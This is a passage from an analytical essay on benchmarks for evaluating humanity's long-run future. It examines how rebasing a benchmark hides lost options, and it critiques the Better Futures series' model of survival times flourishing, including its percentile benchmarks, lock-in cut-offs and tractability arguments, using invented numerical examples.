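A benchmark that stays level doesn't guarantee a good future. Suppose the blocs could put off choosing a plan for another year without lowering the benchmark, and did so every year forever. They would never get the 68. *Thrifty and equalizing policies* deals with this by requiring an optimal policy to be both "thrifty", meaning it makes no irremediable mistakes, and "equalizing", meaning it eventually leaves little still to be gained. A civilization that preserved all its options indefinitely would be thrifty but not equalizing.

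### When the benchmark rises

A benchmark may rise even when it can't be expected to, for example when people have good luck with something they had already allowed for. Bloc A's benchmark of 56 already includes its one in four chance of persuading B to back X. It rises to 68 if A succeeds and falls to 52 if A fails.

An unforeseen discovery is different, because people hadn't included it in their calculation. Suppose that after the settlement somebody invents a cheap way to try out both plans on a small scale, making it possible to reopen the institutions safely. The benchmark might rise from 40 to 70. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes a fixed list of possible events and options, and the discovery adds to that list.

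People who know they have often been pleasantly surprised should allow for that in advance, for instance by giving some probability to options nobody has thought of yet. If they do this well, the benchmark will rise when people discover such options and fall a little when they don't. It should rise on average only if the surprises exceed that allowance. Discoveries can also lower the benchmark, as when researchers identify an unforeseen danger that nobody can remove.

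When the benchmark rises after a discovery, past performance looks worse if we divide it by the new figure. But that is a judgment in hindsight, not a criticism of the people who settled early.

### Recording the original benchmark

Planners have to rebase benchmarks, which means replacing one fixed at an earlier date with one calculated from the present. Cohen (2025), in *Optimal Control*, notes that in standard problems of this kind a strategy that is optimal at the start remains optimal later. Rebasing therefore won't change the blocs' plans if they have followed the best policy so far, but if they have departed from it, the new calculation gives the best way to continue.

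The rebased benchmark is misleading when people use it to judge how well things have gone. A benchmark rebased after the settlement counts only the 10 points lost by running the institutions badly. It leaves out the other 60, although nobody has recovered any of them.

It is therefore worth recording the original benchmark, along with its date, agent and evidence, and reporting the rebased one beside it. A third figure is often useful too, which keeps the original date but uses today's evidence. Suppose historians in the settled world have now established that Y was the right plan:

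| Benchmark for A and B together | Value | Score of the settled history |
|---|---|---|
| From stage 1, on the evidence at stage 1 | 68 | 44% |
| From stage 1, on today's evidence | 100 | 30% |
| From just after the settlement, on today's evidence | 40 | 75% |

The rise of 32 from the first value to the second comes from what people have learned, and the fall of 60 from the second to the third comes from options they have lost. Someone who compared only 68 and 40 would see a net fall of 28 and might not notice that new knowledge had partly hidden a larger loss. The agent has to stay the same in all three rows.

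We should be suspicious of a score that improves because the benchmark fell. Suppose that in one year the expected value of a world's future rises from 30 to 33, while the value of its best policy falls from 68 to 44. Its score rises from 44% to 75%, but measured against the original 68 it would have risen only to 49%. The world's expected value rose by 3 points, while the best it could achieve fell by 24. Reporting both changes in points shows this loss, which a percentage can hide.

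Permanent institutions make the problem worse. If an AI-enforced constitution permits no future worth more than 25, a regime that delivers 25 can report a score of 100% for as long as it lasts, even though it scores 37% against the original 68. Its officials could report this honestly, since they may be doing the best that anyone now can.

An old benchmark can also become misleading if people learn that the original estimate was wrong. Those who set it may have overlooked a danger that made 68 unattainable from the start. In that case, the right response is to correct the stage 1 figure and explain why, while keeping the original on record. The figure should be lowered only because of evidence about what was possible at the time, not because people have since given up some of their options.

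## Using the benchmark to compare survival with flourishing

People also use a benchmark to decide which problems to work on. The fullest published attempt to do this is the *Better Futures* series of August 2025, which MacAskill wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse and Philip Trammell. The series compares two ways to improve the long-run future: making humanity more likely to survive this century, and making the future better if humanity survives. The comparison depends on how much room there is to improve the chance of survival and the quality of the future given survival. The room to improve quality depends on how good the best feasible future is.

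### An exceptionally good future

*No Easy Eutopia* defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well the future could go, so there is about a one in ten thousand chance of a future at least as good. On the series' scale, a best feasible future has a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. A "near-best" future has at least 90% of the best feasible future's value, and a "mostly-great" one at least 50%.

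This definition implicitly specifies a date, a body of evidence and an agent. The date is now, because the distribution covers everything that might follow from the present. The evidence, in MacAskill and Trammell's supplement to the series, is the reader's own probability distribution. The agent is humanity as it might actually behave, because the distribution covers both foolish and wise conduct, each weighted by its probability.

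The best feasible future is therefore the upper end of a forecast, and it can be worth more or less than the result of the best policy. The earlier observer gives the two-bloc world a 50% chance of settling early and, if it doesn't, a 70% chance of a split. This leaves a 9% chance that the blocs will back plan X together and be right, so the best feasible future is worth 100, although the best policy is worth only 68. For another observer, who is virtually certain that the world will settle early and run its institutions as one would expect, the best feasible future is worth 30. Like an actualist benchmark, the best feasible future is worth less when people are less likely to cooperate.

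A future's value can also exceed 1, as MacAskill and Trammell point out. The benchmark is the 99.99th percentile, not the maximum, so such a value is unlikely but possible, unlike the score of 147% in the two-bloc world.

In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill specify the evidence differently, using the probabilities of an observer who is much better informed than we are but still can't predict chaotic processes. They explain that if the benchmark came from each reader's own distribution at the time of reading, the reader could never find out that it was wrong. The observer's remaining ignorance matters too, because for an observer who knew everything, the actual future would sit at every percentile and every civilization would score 100%. How far we fall short therefore depends partly on how much we suppose the observer knows, which "much better informed" leaves fairly open.

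### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell divide the expected value of the future into two factors:

expected value ≈ S × F

S, for Surviving, is the probability that nothing happens this century that virtually guarantees a future of near-zero value. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense, as a fraction of the value of a best feasible future. On the assumption that nothing we do now affects the chance of surviving later centuries, that chance multiplies the value of every option equally and can be left out.

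Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* illustrates the model with S at 80% and F at 10%, figures close to MacAskill's own views. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future's value. Making survival certain and changing nothing else would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future a best feasible one would instead raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, so the problem of non-flourishing is 36 times as large as the problem of non-survival.

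In general, solving non-survival raises S to 1 and gains (1 − S)F, while solving non-flourishing raises F to 1 and gains S(1 − F). So

ratio = S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F)

This ratio is the odds of surviving, S/(1 − S), multiplied by (1 − F)/F, which in the example is 4 × 9 = 36. It grows quickly as S approaches 1 and F approaches 0, reaching 361 when S is 95% and F is 5%, and 9,801 when S is 99% and F is 1%. At the other end of the range that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable, with S at 65% and F at 50%, it is only 1.9.

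Suppose the best feasible future is half as good as we thought, but the futures we expect are as good as before. F doubles to 20% and the ratio falls from 36 to 4 × 4 = 16. If the old benchmark was 100 points, solving non-survival still gains 2 points, but solving non-flourishing now gains 32 instead of 72. Each point added to the benchmark here adds 0.4 to the ratio. The figure of 36 therefore depends heavily on an estimate of the value of a future nobody has seen.

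The ratio can also include losses that better conduct wouldn't prevent. The observer who is unsure whether the blocs will settle early gives a split a probability of 35%. A split is as bad as extinction, so S is 65%. The expected value is 25.2 overall, so it is 38.8 given survival. F is 39% and the ratio is 2.9 if the benchmark is the best feasible future, worth 100. F is 57% and the ratio is 1.4 if the benchmark is the 68 that the blocs could expect from the best policy. About half of the apparent advantage of working on flourishing therefore comes from treating ignorance of the right plan as part of the problem. Including that ignorance is legitimate if research could reveal the right plan, but otherwise nobody can solve that part of the problem.

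One of Forethought's claims holds whether the benchmark, the best feasible future, is worth 50, 100 or a million. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 would do as much good as eliminating the 20% risk, because 0.8 × 12.5 = 1 × 10.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, compares particular actions in the same way. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Write *x* for the action and *b* for the baseline of wasting one's time or money. The action's impact is

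(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The first term is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the futures without one. In the paper's example, governments can form a strong world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce the value of civilization by 5% at all future times. The first term is 0.01K_b and the second is −0.05K_b, so the world government does more harm than good. We can conclude this without knowing how K_b compares with the best feasible future.

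### Why expect so little?

Many of the futures covered by the 10% estimate for F could be wonderful and still fall far short of the best achievable one. *No Easy Eutopia* gives the example of a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, with no wars, hardly any animal suffering and a restored natural world. If value grows with the number of flourishing lives, a civilization that fills a galaxy could be billions of times better than one confined to the solar system. Future people could also be wrong about which digital beings matter, or about what makes a life go well. On some theories of wellbeing, a society that filled its worlds with blissful minds that had no knowledge or friendships would miss nearly everything of value.

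People in such a society might not feel that anything is missing, so they wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake. On other moral views, the same society would be close to perfect. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as nearly best and "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range, and they argue that most plausible views are fussy. The best feasible future always depends on a moral view, so two people who assume the same date, agent and evidence can still have different benchmarks.

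Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a simple model of how one flaw could ruin a future. In the model, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averaging 0.5, the average future is worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth is worth about 0.03. So if value multiplies in this way, a civilization could do well in most respects and still achieve little of what was possible. The model doesn't establish that value does multiply. If we averaged the same factors instead, that future would be worth 0.73.

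### How much depends on the percentile

We can also use the five-factor model to calculate the effect of the choice of percentile. Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition uses the 99.99th percentile, but their worked example uses the 99.9th. The table assumes that S is 80% and that the model describes the futures in which humanity survives.

| Benchmark | Its value | F | Ratio of non-flourishing to non-survival | Chance of a mostly-great future |
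|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 6.5% | 57 | 1.6% |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 4.9% | 78 | 0.6% |
| Maximum | 1 | 3.1% | 124 | 0.08% |

The expected future is the same in every row. Replacing the 99.9th percentile with the maximum more than doubles the ratio and makes a mostly-great future about twenty times less likely. *No Easy Eutopia* suggests calling a view fussy if it gives mostly-great futures a probability below about 1%. By that test, the moral view in this model is fussy if we use the 99.99th percentile but not if we use the 99.9th.

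A factor of two hardly matters if the ratio is 57 or more. The choice of percentile could matter far more if the distribution had a longer upper tail, because its extreme percentiles would be further apart. Value in the five-factor model can't exceed 1, which limits how much the percentile can matter.

A percentile benchmark can also change abruptly. Suppose, in an invented example, that a surviving humanity has a 0.005% chance of a future worth 100 and will otherwise get one worth 10. The great future is too unlikely to reach the 99.99th percentile, so the benchmark is 10. The expected value is just over 10, so F is about 100% and there seems to be no problem of non-flourishing.

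Suppose somebody then discovers a way to raise the chance of the great future to 0.02%. The benchmark rises to 100 and F falls to about 10%. With S at 80%, the ratio goes from roughly 0 to 36, yet prospects have improved slightly, from 10.0045 to 10.018. Conversely, somebody who made the great future less likely again could raise F from 10% to 100%.

We could reduce the jump by using the average value of the best 0.01% of futures instead of a single percentile. In the example, this benchmark is already 55 before the discovery, because half of those futures are worth 100, and it rises to 100 afterward. F still falls from about 18% to 10%. Any benchmark we recalculate from the new prospects can rise faster than the prospects do.

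### Holding the benchmark fixed

MacAskill and Trammell notice a related problem, which is that a world that needed saving from catastrophe was probably in bad shape in other ways too, so we should expect less of its future. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19%, or badly run, with F at 1%. The risk of catastrophe is 2% in the well-run world and 38% in the badly run one. If we learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our efforts, the chance that the world is badly run rises to 95%. The expected value of its future is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, much less than the 10% average of the two worlds.

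By MacAskill and Trammell's own definition, F should start at about 12% rather than 10%, because well-run worlds survive more often and so raise the expected value given survival. Eliminating all the risk would then gain only about 0.4% of the benchmark, compared with 2% in the simple model. Higher risk could also go with higher value given survival. If extremely capable AI needs little computing power, an AI takeover may be more likely, but a world that avoids one could produce more value from the same resources. MacAskill and Trammell find this argument weaker but call the matter debatable.

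In a footnote to this discussion, they warn that F can rise while the expected value of the future falls. This happens if the best feasible future turns out to be much less good than we thought, but we expect civilization to capture a larger fraction of it. Suppose the surviving badly run world, worth 1 on the original scale of 100, could at best reach a future worth 4. A recalculated F would be 25%, although we would have learned that the future is likely to be much worse. They therefore keep using the value of the future we originally regarded as the best feasible, which gives the badly run world 1%.

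Moorhouse and MacAskill give a second reason for holding the benchmark fixed. If an action doubled the value of every possible future, a recalculated benchmark would double too, so F wouldn't change. They want "best feasible future" always to refer to the same future, whatever later becomes possible.

Fixing the benchmark corrects comparisons between actions, because a score is then the future's expected value divided by a constant, so it rises exactly when the expected value rises. In the example of the unlikely great future, the discovery now counts as a small improvement whether the benchmark is fixed at 10 or at 100.

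It doesn't tell us which of those figures to fix as the benchmark. At 10, working on flourishing seems pointless, and at 100, non-flourishing is 36 times as large a problem as non-survival. We also still have to multiply F by S, because F can rise while expected value falls. If every badly run world in MacAskill and Trammell's example destroyed itself, F would rise from 12% to 19% because only well-run worlds would survive. But the chance of survival would fall from 80% to 49%, and expected value from 9.6% to 9.3%.

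### Where survival ends

The ratio also depends on what counts as surviving. MacAskill and Trammell treat a future as near zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of 0. An AI takeover that leaves a future worth 0.05% of the best feasible one counts as a failure to survive, while one that leaves a future worth 0.2% counts as survival with very little flourishing. They admit that this division of takeovers is unintuitive, but they couldn't find a better line. Because the cut-off is a fraction of the benchmark, halving the benchmark can also turn a failure to survive into survival.

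A different cut-off can reverse the conclusion. In these invented figures, S is 80% and F is 10% by MacAskill and Trammell's definitions:

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Near-total loss | 20% | 0 |
| Poor values or institutions locked in | 70% | 2 |
| Good future | 10% | 66 |

The expected value is 8. If the poor lock-in counts as survival, solving non-survival gains 2 points and solving non-flourishing gains 72, as before. We could instead count every future worth less than 10 as an existential catastrophe. The probability of survival is then only 10%. Preventing all existential catastrophes would raise the expected value from 8 to 66, a gain of 58, while perfecting the good futures would gain only 3.4. Existential catastrophe is 17 times as large a problem as non-flourishing by this definition, although the benchmark and the probability of each future haven't changed.

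Owen Cotton-Barratt makes a related point in the comments on *Against Maxipok*, a short version of *Beyond Existential Risk*. "Maxipok" is Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the rule would be justified if nearly all likely futures were either close to worthless or extremely good, whatever we did. Cotton-Barratt finds that assumption implausibly strong and proposes a weaker one, that most of the things that could become locked in and move us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. On his view, they would therefore be existential catastrophes themselves.

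If this is right, much of the work that MacAskill classes as promoting flourishing is also work against existential catastrophe. A campaigner who prevents a bad constitution from becoming permanent does the same amount of good whichever label is used. But the labels matter if people use them to divide a budget, because a fund for "existential risk" that covers only extinction and AI takeover will leave out the 70% chance of a poor lock-in.

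*Beyond Existential Risk* offers two reasons to expect futures of intermediate value. Different groups may end up with different shares of the universe's resources, and if only some of them use their share well, the total value could fall anywhere between nothing and the best. We should also be uncertain whether futures really divide into two clusters, and averaging a two-cluster distribution with a spread-out one leaves some probability on intermediate values. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* replies that if there were vast numbers of groups, their differences would average out, and most futures would have similar totals. This works only if the groups' choices are largely independent. If they all inherit the same mistaken view of digital beings, for instance, the mistake won't average out however many groups there are.

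Cotton-Barratt also objects that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might actually follow. The world government example shows that Maxipok can give bad advice, but not that another rule would do better on the whole. This seems a fair criticism of the paper's practical recommendations, though not of its claim that other kinds of work can compete with reducing existential risk.

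Even the zero of the scale is open to dispute. MacAskill and Trammell think alien civilizations might settle our part of the universe if we didn't. Suppose aliens would, in expectation, use half the resources we would have used, and use them as well as we would. If the two civilizations split what both wanted, our presence would displace 2.5 points of alien value, a quarter of our own expected 10. We would then add 7.5 points in expectation and 97.5 at best. F falls from 10% to 7.7% and the ratio rises from 36 to 48, because our survival matters less if someone else would have taken our place.

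### A larger problem may be harder to solve

How much good we can do by working on a problem depends on more than its scale, so MacAskill and Trammell also consider how neglected each problem is and how tractable, meaning how much progress extra effort would achieve. They estimate that non-flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale than non-survival and 10 to 100 times more neglected, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. If neglectedness and tractability cancel out, as they suggest, work on flourishing should still do about 100 times as much good. They conclude only that flourishing is at least comparable to survival in priority. That caution seems wise, since tractability is the least certain of the estimates and MacAskill regards it as the strongest objection to the series.

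Some of the evidence that flourishing is neglected also suggests that it is intractable. People don't want to die, and the US government values reductions in risk at around $10 million for each life they are expected to save. By that measure, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. As people come to understand the dangers, they may support much more work on survival. There is no comparable demand for, say, a good allocation of distant galaxies. Many of the obvious steps towards flourishing also need other people's agreement, and some of the decisions come later in the development of advanced AI, when today's research may be irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell add that new fields take years to become useful, so work on flourishing looks better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away.

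They reply with a general argument that problems seldom differ enormously in tractability. Suppose that each doubling of resources solves 10% of an ordinary problem. If another problem were ten times less tractable, each doubling would solve 1% of it, and solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the ordinary one. Most problems that people can make any progress on should therefore lie within a fairly narrow range of tractability.

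This argument is weak when the size of the problem depends on a benchmark. Suppose an action raises the value of surviving futures from 10 to 10.9. It solves 1% of the problem if the best feasible future is worth 100, and 2.25% if it is worth 50. If S is 80%, the gain is 0.72 points either way, because the smaller problem is proportionally more tractable. But someone who assumes that doubling resources solves 10% of any problem will conclude that the action's whole field becomes more valuable whenever the ceiling rises. Discovering that the best feasible future is ten times better than we thought wouldn't by itself make that future easier to approach. Estimating the points an action would gain is safer than multiplying a huge scale by a typical tractability.

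The better reply is that research on AI takeover once faced similar doubts. A decade or so before the series appeared, it seemed so speculative that MacAskill and Trammell themselves doubted anyone could make progress, and hardly any organizations offered jobs or accepted donations for it. Researchers then found more promising lines of work and started organizations to pursue them, and the field became tractable. The same might happen with the governance of space or the choice of values for AI systems, and people can already work on small versions of these problems, such as who may mine asteroids. This is a good reason to explore them, but AI safety is only one case, and we remember it because it grew.

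Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* adds a rule of thumb that, when several factors multiply, people working on one should act as if they are optimistic about the others. Suppose F is equally likely to be 1% or 19% and, unlike in the earlier example, is independent of the risk of extinction. Preventing extinction is then worth 19 times as much if F is 19% as if it is 1%, so 95% of the expected benefit comes from the 19% case. People working on survival should therefore plan mainly for worlds that are likely to flourish. Forethought's second rule is to prefer problems whose difficulty is better known, other things being equal. The paper describes the difference its model makes as meaningful but not game-changing.

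### Aiming at the best future or at a better one

An ambitious benchmark might encourage people to gamble, like the planner in the settled world who was determined to get back to 68, but the series doesn't require them to treat the benchmark as a target. *No Easy Eutopia* points out that the threshold for a mostly-great future has no special significance. On its scale, going from 10% to 20% of the best feasible value is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%. If most of the achievable gains lie in modest improvements to the most likely futures, then by the same reasoning people should pursue those improvements.

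The objection is harder to answer when the long shot does have the higher expected value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long shot has a 20% chance of a future worth 100 and otherwise leads to extinction, while a safe plan guarantees a future worth 15. The long shot has an expected value of 20. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that, if they are right about how hard it is to reach a near-best future, we should hope for a 60–40 gamble between such a future and extinction over a guarantee of many futures that seem truly wonderful. But they add that it could still be wrong to *choose* the gamble, for instance because we shouldn't take such risks on other people's behalf. The distinction is sensible, but it means that a ranking by expected value can't settle what people should do. Anyone who uses the ratio of 36 to set priorities needs to say whether they accept such gambles.

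MacAskill later proposes a less risky aim. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), he complains that almost nobody has described a good society for the period after AI far surpasses human abilities. He suggests aiming for "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. In such a state, existential risk would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain open and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. Forethought contrasts this with utopianism, which works out an ideal society and then aims for it, and which has a bad track record. Viatopia could take the form of a long period of collective reflection, but there may be other forms.

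Aiming for viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself well, lets us pursue a high benchmark without knowing what the best future looks like. In the two-bloc world, the treaty that sets up a joint way to choose a plan is a step towards viatopia, because the blocs can sign it before they know which plan is right. But such a state is good only if society is likely to guide itself well, not just able to. The treaty would achieve nothing if it left the blocs as likely to split as before.

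People also have to agree on the steps towards viatopia. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggests that rival powers could more easily agree not to end the world than agree on which values, or even which decision procedures, to make permanent. Without such agreement, an attempt to improve the future could become one side's attempt to impose its own plan. This is a strong reason to start with measures that rivals can accept without first agreeing on the best future, such as the temporary ban on claiming resources in space that *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests.
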